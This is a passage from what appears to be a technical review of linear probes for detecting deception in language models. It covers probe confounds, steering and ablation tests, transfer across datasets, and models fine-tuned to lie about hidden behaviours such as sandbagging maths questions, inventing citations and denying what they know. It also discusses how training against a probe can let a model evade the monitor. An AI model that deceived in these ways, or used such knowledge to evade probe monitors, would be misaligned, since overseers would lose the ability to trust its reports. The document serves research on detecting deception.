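| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model answers with a letter, and the label each letter stands for changes from trial to trial. The probe reads the last token before the answer.

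A probe trained only on allies is the same whether researchers label the data with the true value or the expected answer, because the two labels always match. With rivals, the labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1. A probe that scores far below chance for the truth therefore scores equally far above chance for the expected answer.

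Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test trial. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs, so the first probe's low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

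The model of truth and polarity explains how this can happen. Suppose the true value shifts the average activation by u or −u, and the expected answer shifts it by v or −v, where u and v are perpendicular. A mean-difference probe trained on ally trials uses the direction u + v. As with negated statements, it ranks rival trials backwards when v is longer than u. If u has length 2, v has length 3 and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the probe is almost perfect on ally trials but has an AUROC of 0.025 on rival trials. Training on equal numbers of both gives the direction u, which has an AUROC of 0.998 on rival trials.

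This also fits how the scores change with depth. In one Gemma run, the ally-trained truth probe's AUROC fell from a perfect score earlier in the network to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. The truth direction in Llama-2-7b-chat similarly reverses over a range of layers as the model prepares its answer.

The labels don't determine which of the two a probe will learn. Two other models learned to always give rivals the same value, so about half of their answers were false. The expected answer was still the opposite of the truth, but the ally-trained probes predicted the truth with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

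Testing a probe on additional honest examples doesn't help either. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to lie to rivals and compared two probes under one wording. One probe was fitted to ally trials under that wording, the other to ally trials under a different wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. Refitting the probe for each of 14 wordings gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A study that refits its probe for every prompt or model can therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in what the model represents.

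The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples as the ally-trained one, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Training it also required labeled examples of lies, which researchers won't have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Because the prompt states the value of the flag, the probe may also have detected a copy of that value that the model never used.

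To test this last possibility, Jayabahu made the model work out the flag by comparing two numbers. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both groups reached 1.000 at layer 4 when the prompt stated the value. When the model had to work it out, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, so it wasn't just detecting a word from the prompt. But none of the models lied reliably in this version of the game, so the test doesn't reproduce the most important case.

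Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains published scores below chance, including the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found on MASK, only that such a score can't by itself show that a model has lost or hidden the truth. The same problem could affect a monitor that compares a truth probe's output with the model's answer. If the probe has actually learned the expected answer, the two will agree whenever the model tells the expected lie, and the monitor will miss it.

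### Control tasks

A probe might also succeed by memorising its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this, using probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by learning which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe may be doing well on the real task because it can memorise words, even if the model doesn't represent the property clearly.

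To test whether a probe is recognising scenarios rather than deception, researchers could give each scenario a random label and have the model respond to it several times. They would train one probe to predict deception and another to predict the random labels, using some of the responses, and test both on the rest. If accuracy was 90% on deception but 85% on the random labels, much of the deception probe's success could come from recognising scenarios. Recognising scenarios helps most when some produce mostly lies and others mostly honest answers. It doesn't help if every scenario has one honest and one deceptive answer.

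Shuffling the labels of individual responses can reveal whether choosing the best layer or penalty inflates a probe's score. It doesn't test whether the probe has memorised scenarios, because two responses to the same scenario can then get different labels, which makes memorisation useless and keeps the score near chance. When *Confidently Deceptive* repeated its selection procedure on shuffled labels, 95% of the resulting AUROCs were below about 0.54.

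Neither test can rule out the instruction, style or length, because these go with the real labels and not with random ones. A probe that detected only the instruction to lie would have high selectivity. To detect that kind of error, a study needs a comparison for each feature that might stand in for deception:

| What the probe might detect | Test | Expected result if it detects deception |
|---|---|---|
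| An instruction to lie | compare honest and deceptive responses to the same prompt | it still ranks them well |
| Writing style | use unseen styles, with the layer fixed in advance | AUROC barely changes |
| Wording | compare with a language model that reads the text, with and without the prompt | the probe detects lies that the reader misses |
| Length or entropy | match responses on both, and try random directions | it beats nearly all random directions |
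| The expected answer | include cases where the true and expected answers differ | it flags lies that the task expects |
| Familiar scenarios | give each scenario a random label | accuracy is much lower on the random labels |

The same-prompt comparison is probably the hardest to set up, because it needs prompts that a model sometimes answers with a lie and sometimes with the truth. Obedient models rarely do both when they are directly instructed to lie or be honest. Scenarios that give a model a reason to lie without telling it to, like the insider-trading one, work better, but researchers then have to determine which responses are lies.

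## Whether the model uses the direction a probe finds

A probe could pass all these tests and still detect something that has no effect on what the model writes. It only needs the activations to differ between deceptive and honest responses. What the later layers do with that difference determines whether it affects the output.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. The first tracks the answer the model is about to give, and the second holds a trace of the system prompt that is 4 higher when the prompt asks for a lie. The later layers compute how strongly the model favors "True" over "False" as

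m = 3x₁ + 0·x₂

A probe on x₂ has an AUROC of 0.998, but changing x₂ cannot change the answer. The Gemma probes that recognised an instruction to lie even when the model answered correctly may have detected a trace of the instruction that, like x₂, does not affect the answer.

### Adding, removing and swapping

To find out whether the later layers use a direction, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its behavior changes. There are three common ways to do this.

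Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream, usually at every token the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. If the model starts lying when researchers add v and stops when they subtract it, the later layers respond to v. This result doesn't show that the model's ordinary lies arise from changes along v.

Ablation tests that more directly by removing the differences between examples along v. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models choose which language to write in, uses the form

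h′ = h − (v·(h − μ))v

where v has length 1 and μ is the average activation. Every example then has the same, average value along v. If the model stops lying, its lies depended on this direction. If nothing changes, either the later layers don't use the direction or they can get the same information from another one.

Leaving out μ sets the value along v to zero. If that value is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, zeroing it removes the difference of 2 but also lowers every activation by about 5 along v, and this overall drop may itself change the model's answers.

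Activation swapping, or patching, doesn't require a probe. Researchers run the same question under an honest and a deceptive prompt, then copy some activations from the honest run into the deceptive run. If the model then answers honestly, replacing those activations was enough to change its answer. But each copied activation includes every difference the prompts caused at that point in the network, so the result shows which location affects the answer but not which direction does.

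Large changes can also make the model produce garbled text, which contains no lie and so could be miscounted as a success. Researchers therefore check whether the output is still coherent and repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), subtracting a fabrication direction in Llama-3.1-70B turned 86% or 97% of made-up answers honest (25 or 28 of 29 scenarios), depending on which examples the direction came from. Random directions did the same for 35% on average, which shows why the second check matters. With only 29 scenarios, the first two percentages are imprecise, but both are far above the random average.

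### Swapping honest activations into a lying model

*Localizing Lying in Llama* tested Llama-2-70b-chat on true-or-false questions. When told to lie, the model answered 2% of them correctly. Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into the lying run, at the last 25 tokens, raised its accuracy to 63%.

The researchers then left out one attention head at a time (a head is one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part) and found 46 whose absence lowered accuracy. Copying only those heads, 0.9% of all heads in the network, gave 83% accuracy. Copying them in the other direction, from a lying run into an honest one, lowered accuracy on the same kind of question from 96% to 20%.

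The researchers chose the heads using 50 scientific facts and one pair of prompts, and the effect was weaker on some other topics. On statements about inventions, for example, the lying model reached only 40% after the swap, compared with 81% for the honest one. The experiment is still good evidence that a small part of the network controls instructed lying on simple questions, but it doesn't show whether a linear probe's direction captures what those heads pass on.

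### Early evidence from steering

Marks and Tegmark tested probe directions themselves. They showed Llama-2 models a few statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabeled one about the meaning of a Spanish word. They then added a truth direction to the activations at the end of that statement, in a set of layers that swapping had shown to matter. For false statements, the effect is

(PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

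where PD is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). PD⁻ is its value for false statements, PD⁺ for true ones, and PD* for false ones after steering. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

| Training data | Direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
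| Statements about cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Statements about cities | mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

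The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but on the 13B model the mean difference had the larger effect in all ten comparisons, including four with other training data. On the 70B model, it had the larger effect in seven of ten, mostly by smaller margins.

The last two rows show that a direction can also influence the model's judgment of truth even when it classifies truth poorly. The training text for these rows contains no factual claims, only likely and unlikely final words. Probes trained on it classify truth poorly, but the mean difference still had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model. Truth and likelihood are strongly correlated on the Spanish statements (0.95 in the 70B model), so raising apparent likelihood may be enough to change the label.

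These experiments change how a model judges a statement, which isn't the same as making it lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure to deception but also steers the model while it generates text, because the two tests can give different results.

When Zou and colleagues subtracted their honesty direction from a model's activations as it wrote, the model claimed that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. Adding the direction made a model that had been told to lie answer correctly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding a fixed direction raised the accuracy of the 13B Llama-2 chat model from 35.9% to 42.4%. Accuracy reached 54.0% when they instead computed a new vector for each question from the difference between the model's activations under a truthful and an untruthful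 prompt.

A separate experiment compared several ways of finding a direction for how desirable a situation is. The logistic regression direction classified best but barely changed the model's behavior, while the mean difference direction did well on both.

### Why the best classifier can be a poor intervention

The two-Gaussian picture explains this pattern. The best direction for classification is Σ⁻¹δ, which corrects the mean difference δ for the covariance Σ. But adding δ moves the honest distribution exactly onto the deceptive one, so any later computation on those activations, linear or not, gives the same results as it would for deceptive activations. Adding a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ generally doesn't make the two distributions match.

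In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, deception shifts only the first coordinate, by 2, and the best classifier uses the direction (1, −0.8). To raise the classifier's score by the full gap between the classes along this direction, we have to add (1.22, −0.98). If the later layers use only the first coordinate, adding this vector has 61% of the effect of adding δ. It also lowers the second coordinate by almost one standard deviation, although deception doesn't change that coordinate.

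Marks and Tegmark scaled their vectors in this way, so each vector moved its own probe's score by one full gap. If the angle between the logistic direction and δ is φ, the logistic vector then shifts activations along δ only cos²φ times as far as δ does. If only the shift along δ affected the model's output, an angle of 66° would explain the whole difference between 0.77 and 0.13 in the table. Some of the logistic probe's disadvantage may therefore come from its smaller shift along δ.

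Neither vector necessarily has the largest effect for its length. If the later layers compute r·h, adding v to h changes the result by r·v, which is largest for a given length of v when v points along r. The direction r depends on the model's weights, whereas δ and Σ depend on the examples.

Even the mean difference can fail as an intervention. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onward, a probe could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 1.000. They hoped that steering toward "invented" would make the model decline to answer, but adding the mean difference made it decline less often. This is less surprising given that the model already made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities, and adding the mean difference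 makes an activation look more like those the model has for such questions. A direction that promotes words typical of refusals worked better, but it was about 83° from a direction that detects invented entities.

### Mixed results for deception directions

Recent attempts to steer models with deception directions have produced different results. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) steered QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, along the direction of a deception probe. This lowered dishonesty on multiple-choice questions by 22% or raised it by 27%, depending on the sign of the steering. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) added a mean-difference honesty direction at every layer when a probe predicted that an AI agent would deceive. Of 216 runs that had been deceptive without steering, 121 became honest and 7 produced invalid output.

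*Rift* (2026) found a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but adding it to Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't produce coherent lies, and subtracting it restored the truth in none of eight cases. With only eight cases, a true success rate of 30% would give zero successes about 6% of the time. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) used a deception probe to steer a model in 27 scenarios where it could disclose a hidden fact. Steering with the probe's direction and its opposite changed disclosure by +2 and −9 percentage points, compared with −6 to +4 for two random directions. The intervals are wide enough to allow an effect of 15 to 20 points.

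The positive results don't show that the probes detect what drives the lies. *Strategic Dishonesty* concludes from its steering that its probes rely on mechanisms that help cause dishonest answers, but steering can also work along the direction of a probe that mostly detects a trace the model doesn't use. If the instruction to lie also shifts x₁ by −1 in the example at the start of this section, the best probe uses the direction (−1, 4). Steering along it changes the answer only through x₁, but x₂, the unused trace, provides 16/17 of the probe's d′².

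Luikham's results show that the best token position for detecting deception can also differ from the best one for steering. At the last token of the prompt, a probe for uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of only 53%, compared with 93% on the response tokens. Yet the mean differences from the last prompt token gave the best steering vectors. This may be because Luikham rescaled every vector to the same length before steering, so a shift too small to detect reliably can still supply a useful direction.

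### Splitting a probe into sparse features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided a probe into smaller parts to see which of them affect the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation in two steps:

f = σ(W h + b)

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ + c

The first step, the encoder, computes the activity of each of k features, using a function σ that sets most of the activities to zero. The second step, the decoder, adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each weighted by its feature's activity. The vectors b and c are constants. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates, so the method itself separates reading from writing.

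Tiwari and colleagues used the truth direction of Bürger and colleagues as their probe, which wasn't trained to detect deception. They tested it in the instructed-deception setting of Long and colleagues. The prompt tells Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that it is "a dishonest AI assistant" and asks it to assess a statement incorrectly, answering only "True" or "False". At layer 20 of 42, on the last token of the prompt, the probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

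Tiwari and colleagues ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking uses the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how well a feature's direction dᵢ lines up with the probe's weights w. The other uses the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much a small change in the feature would affect that preference. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

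They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation and counted how often the answer flipped. The table also gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
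| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Features high in both rankings flipped twice as many answers as the features best aligned with the probe, but changed the probe's score much less. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone aren't enough to identify the features the model uses.

To find the features in the first row, the researchers looked for a small set that reproduces the probe's score, without using the model's answers. Removing them flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. In this case, though, the features that drive the probe's score also affect behavior. Alignment is a poor guide to a feature's effect on either the score or behavior because it ignores how active the feature is. A feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score, which is its activity times its alignment.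 A feature with an alignment of 2 and an activity of 0.1 therefore contributes 0.2, while one with an alignment of 0.5 and an activity of 10 contributes 5.

The flips also didn't make the model more honest. With 16 shared features removed, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements; 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The deceptive prompt had evidently biased the model toward "True" more than it had made it lie consistently.

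Some of the imbalance could come from setting the features to zero. If the features normally push every answer somewhat toward "True", removing them pushes every answer toward "False". Setting each feature to its average instead would remove only the differences between statements and show how many flips remain. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the output stayed coherent, but the check only required the model to answer "True" or "False".

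The method also depends on the autoencoder capturing what the probe detects. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for code that cheats on tests, the reconstructed activations kept only 26% of the gap in the probe's score. Removing features barely changed the probe's predictions on the original activations.

Interpreting individual features is also risky. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features that were most active when a model wrote disclaimers about being an AI. Steering with them produced a contemplative tone in one model and text written as "we" in another. Amplifying a feature that is active during lies might likewise do something other than make the model lie.

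### When a monitor needs a causal direction

A probe can help select transcripts for people to review even if its direction doesn't cause lying and no later layer uses it. The direction only has to accompany lies reliably in the kind of responses being monitored. Measuring how well the probe ranks new responses of that kind tests this. A failed steering experiment isn't evidence against using the probe this way.

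Developers who want to make a model more honest by changing its activations need a causal direction, and so does anyone who claims that a probe has found the mechanism behind a lie. A direction that steers the model well may still detect deception poorly, so steering and detection need separate tests.

Whether the model uses the direction matters more when the model is trained further. If developers reward a model for low probe scores, training can remove a direction the model doesn't use, which lowers the scores without changing its answers. Training for an unrelated purpose could also remove it. In the example, reducing x₂ by 4 would make the probe miss every lie and change nothing else. If the probe used only x₁, lowering its score would change the answers, unless the model learned to produce the same lies through another direction. A probe is therefore harder to evade if it reads a direction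 the model uses, but it still needs to be tested again after training.

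## Whether a probe trained on one kind of deception detects another

A probe used as a monitor has to detect kinds of lies that weren't in its training data, so researchers test probes on other datasets. They usually report the results as a transfer matrix, in which each row is the dataset a probe was trained on and each column is a dataset it was tested on without refitting. The diagonal cells show results on held-out examples from the training dataset, and the other cells measure transfer.

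The table gives the matrices from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* for two Gemma 3 models. The datasets are the study's factual questions, role-play scenarios and MASK set.

| Trained on | 4B: factual | 4B: role-play | 4B: MASK | 27B: factual | 27B: role-play | 27B: MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
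| MASK set | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Every probe is almost perfect on its own kind of data. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that a probe trained on one dataset would score at least 0.90 on the others if a single direction encoded deception. None of the 24 transfer tests across four model sizes reached 0.90. The highest score was 0.874, from the role-play probe on the factual questions in the 4B model.

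The study concludes that no universal probe is possible, but its matrices can't establish that because each probe was trained on only one dataset. A single probe can detect two kinds of deception even if the probe for each kind fails on the other, as the example of two directions 120° apart showed.

The angle between two deception directions can't fully explain the matrices either. In the 12B model, the probe trained on factual questions scored an AUROC of 0.753 on the MASK set, while the MASK probe scored 0.442 on the factual questions. For mean-difference probes trained on datasets A and B, the gap between the class means is δ_A·δ_B whether the A probe scores B or the B probe scores A, so in the two-Gaussian model both AUROCs should be on the same side of 0.5. Logistic regression can produce scores on opposite sides because it corrects for the noise in its own training set, and that noise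 differs between datasets. Poor transfer may therefore partly reflect differences in topic or format.

### Reversed rankings

An AUROC of 0.147 means an honest response outscored a deceptive one in 85.3% of pairs. A probe whose direction was unrelated to the MASK labels would have an AUROC of about 0.5. This probe's direction separates the two classes quite well, but with the sign reversed, so multiplying its scores by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.853.

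Without that correction, the probe is worse than guessing. In the two-Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.147 corresponds to a d′ of −1.5. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses, the probe would catch fewer than one lie in 10,000. Random flagging at the same rate would catch one in 100.

Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether high or low scores indicate lies. They need labeled examples from the new dataset, but a few are enough. If they compared five independent pairs of one honest and one deceptive response and went with the majority, they would choose the correct sign 97% of the time. No such pairs exist for a kind of deception that nobody has caught yet. Reversing the sign permanently wouldn't work either, because the probe would then misrank the lies it was trained on.

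When a dataset's classes are easy to separate, a probe only slightly off perpendicular to the dataset's best direction can have a very high or very low AUROC. For example, if the MASK classes are 5 standard deviations apart along their best direction, a probe at 107° to that direction, just 17° past perpendicular, has an AUROC of 0.15. A strongly reversed ranking therefore doesn't mean that two kinds of deception are opposites inside the model.

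Averaging AUROCs over a transfer matrix can hide probes that rank the classes in reverse. Two probes with AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, the same as chance, even though both separate the classes well.

### Whether the choice of layer explains poor transfer

Each probe in the matrices used the layer that worked best for its own training data, which may be the wrong layer for another dataset. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* checked this by refitting each probe, on its original training data, at the layer that worked best for the test dataset. The average AUROC fell slightly, by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model. In the 27B model, the MASK probe's score on the factual questions fell from 0.402 to 0.298, further below chance.

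The study's numbers for this test don't agree with its own matrices. It says that the starting condition repeats the transfer tests, but it reports much higher averages for them:

| Average AUROC | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Six transfer cells of the matrix | 0.575 | 0.418 |
| Same condition, as reported in the layer test | 0.711 | 0.602 |
| All nine cells of the matrix, including the diagonal | 0.716 | 0.612 |

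The reported averages for the refitted probes on other datasets, 0.663 and 0.574, may mistakenly include the diagonal, where probes score nearly perfectly on their own datasets. Including the diagonal gives values close to the reported ones, but doesn't match them exactly. If this is the error, the refitted probes averaged about 0.49 and 0.36 on other datasets. Replacing every AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value doesn't explain the reported averages, since it gives 0.636 and 0.674.

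The finding that refitting didn't help probably still holds, because it compares two averages from the same test. But it covers only one alternative layer per dataset, and the best layer on such easy data is close to arbitrary.

### Smaller models and *Liars' Bench*

An independent replication from August 2026 found similarly poor transfer with the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging responses of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, all written by Llama-3.3-70B. The replication used activations from five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters as they processed these responses, and trained a separate probe on each dataset. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 when probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.468 over 30 tests on a different dataset.

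Much of the shortfall comes from one pair of datasets. The role-play probes scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models, while the other 25 tests averaged 0.52. None of the five models was deceiving anyone. They were all processing the same text from another model, so a reversal in all five suggests a cause in the text. The role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions, so a feature such as tone or length could correlate with lying in one set and with honesty in the other.

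Moustafa and colleagues found reversals on *Liars' Bench* as well. On the questions where Mistral denies hazardous knowledge, their logistic probe trained on DolusChat had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14. At the default threshold, it caught 1% of the lies at the early layer and none at the deeper one. With the sign reversed, it would have done almost as well as probes trained on those questions. This is possibly because a model that denies knowledge gives a cautious answer, which may resemble the honest answers in DolusChat more than the invented ones.

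The sign even changed between the two depths on the harm-pressure questions with wrong choices. A DolusChat probe that read the token after a follow-up question about deception still scored only between 0.12 and 0.55 on the four *Liars' Bench* sets. Cooney and colleagues report that balanced accuracy was also near chance in many settings in the original *Liars' Bench* tests.

### Models trained to lie

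Auditors most want to detect a model that acquired a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it without being prompted to lie. Researchers imitate this case by fine-tuning models to give false answers, but a model trained this way may have come to believe those answers or may repeat them by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of these models believe the opposite of what they say.

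Asking a model whether it has a hidden behavior isn't a reliable check. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, from which researchers built many of these deceptive models, gave false confessions on 17.5% to 20% of questions about four hidden behaviors, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 trained liars of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both models reason in writing before they answer. The liars have seven hidden behaviors:

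- avoiding or redirecting requests that could harm animals
- praising the work of anyone who appears to be an Anthropic researcher
- inventing citations in answers about AI safety
- presenting itself as better than rival models
- assuming that the user is female
- assuming that the user is male
- deliberately failing maths questions asked in English

One of the 14 combinations of behavior and base model wouldn't lie consistently, so the team left it out. They made each liar as follows:

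1. Write a system prompt that describes the behavior. It tells the model to think about the behavior openly in its reasoning but to deny it in its answers.
2. Have another model write about 2,000 questions, some that call for the behavior and some that don't, and add ordinary trivia.
3. Let the base model answer under the system prompt, and have a third model make small corrections.
4. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune the base model on the transcripts.

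For example, when a user asks one of the resulting models to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine *contente*. When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, its reasoning identifies the user as female and includes a plan to deny knowing this. It then answers that it has no information.

To verify the beliefs, the researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning clearly showed them. That reasoning was part of the training text, so the models might only be repeating it. The researchers therefore also tested the models on new tasks that required the belief without mentioning it. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat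 users as female still assumed they were male 23% of the time.

Each model in the test answered direct questions about its hidden behavior, mixed with control questions about things it had no reason to hide, such as whether it knew the user's age. Cooney and colleagues used the four detectors from their comparison of 31 models. They retrained all but the judge for each model, always on instructed lies. The follow-up probe was trained on conversations about which country a city is in, where the model was told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then insist that it had told the truth. The table gives median scores for the three retrained detectors.

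| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The response probe and the follow-up probe rank the trained liars' answers equally well, both with an AUROC of 0.75. Cooney and colleagues say that the follow-up probe keeps the most signal, which is true of balanced accuracy, where it scores 0.65 and the response probe scores 0.52. In the two-Gaussian model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 has a balanced accuracy of 0.54 if its threshold flags 1% of honest answers, which is close to the response probe's score, and 0.68 at the best threshold, which is close to the follow-up probe's. The follow-up probe's advantage seems to come mostly from where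 its threshold happens to fall.

The same calculation suggests that a bit less than half of the response probe's fall, from 0.85 to 0.52, comes from a worse ranking. The rest comes from the threshold, which the researchers set on everyday responses and which doesn't suit these questions. This split is approximate because the published figures are medians over several models.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning caused the failures by giving an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender secret. The response probe also failed on this model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it can't detect this kind of denial even when the denial is prompted rather than trained. The follow-up probe worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its weaker results on the trained gender models probably come from the fine-tuning.

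The judge, which also reads the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly due to how they selected examples. They trained the models to reason openly about their secrets and then discarded responses whose reasoning didn't show the belief.

For example, suppose the reasoning reveals the model's belief in 60% of its lies, and the judge catches 90% of those lies but only 10% of the others. It would catch 58% of all lies. After the researchers remove the lies where the reasoning doesn't reveal the belief, it catches 90% of the rest. The 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would do on a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its belief.

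All 13 lying models learned from transcripts generated with a system prompt, so they may resemble prompted models more than a model that developed a hidden goal in ordinary training would. Cooney and colleagues also didn't train any of them to evade the detectors, and training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable even on lies it previously detected.

### Languages, model families and ways of lying

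*Rift* reports much better transfer for a probe trained on lies that Qwen2.5-1.5B told in English about capital cities. The probe had an AUROC of 1.000 when tested in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The AUROC stayed at 1.000 after the researcher added neutral filler to the honest prompts to make them as long as the deceptive ones, so prompt length does not explain the result.

All these tests used the same kind of deception, though. Every deceptive prompt asked the model to play a fiction game that required a false answer, while the honest prompts asked a plain question. A probe that detected only the request to play the game would produce the same result if the model represented that request similarly in English and Chinese. *Rift* raises this concern about its tests across subjects, where probes trained on geography also scored 1.000 on science and history.

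For transfer between model families, the paper had to compare activations of different widths. It gave three models the same 48 neutral prompts and described every other activation h by its cosine similarity to each of the 48 resulting activations:

r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a₄₈))

Probes trained on one of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98. The average was 0.82 when the test also switched from the fiction game to a bluffing game, in which the model invents its own lie. This is the paper's best evidence that probes transfer between ways of lying, although both games ask the model to say something false.

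Adding neutral filler to the honest prompts to match prompt lengths had little effect on transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, where scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But it lowered the Qwen probe's score on Phi-3 from 0.96 to nearly 0, almost completely reversing the ranking. *Rift* suggests that Phi-3 may react unusually strongly to the filler, but leaves the question open.

### Choosing components that transfer

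Even if a probe's full direction transfers badly, part of it might transfer well. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) looked for such a part in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on different subsets of the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, then tested them on the sandbagging set and the two insider-trading sets.

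One method starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the AUROC on labeled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights still come only from role-play. Another method needs no labels from the test dataset and instead has a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The model describes the contrast between them and rates from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating, a 6, in two runs.

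| Test set | All activations | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the third set, the insider-trading confirmation, the probe on all activations already reached 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

Yoo and Skapars conclude from the last column that a small transferable subspace exists. But a search that uses test labels can find one even if the two kinds of deception have nothing in common. Suppose each of 100 independent components separates the classes by 0.3 standard deviations in both datasets, but the signs in one dataset are unrelated to those in the other. About half of the signs will agree by chance. A probe on all 100 components will score about 0.5 on the new dataset, but a probe on only the 50 whose signs agree will score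 0.93. Testing on held-out examples from the new dataset doesn't prevent this, because the same signs agree in those examples too.

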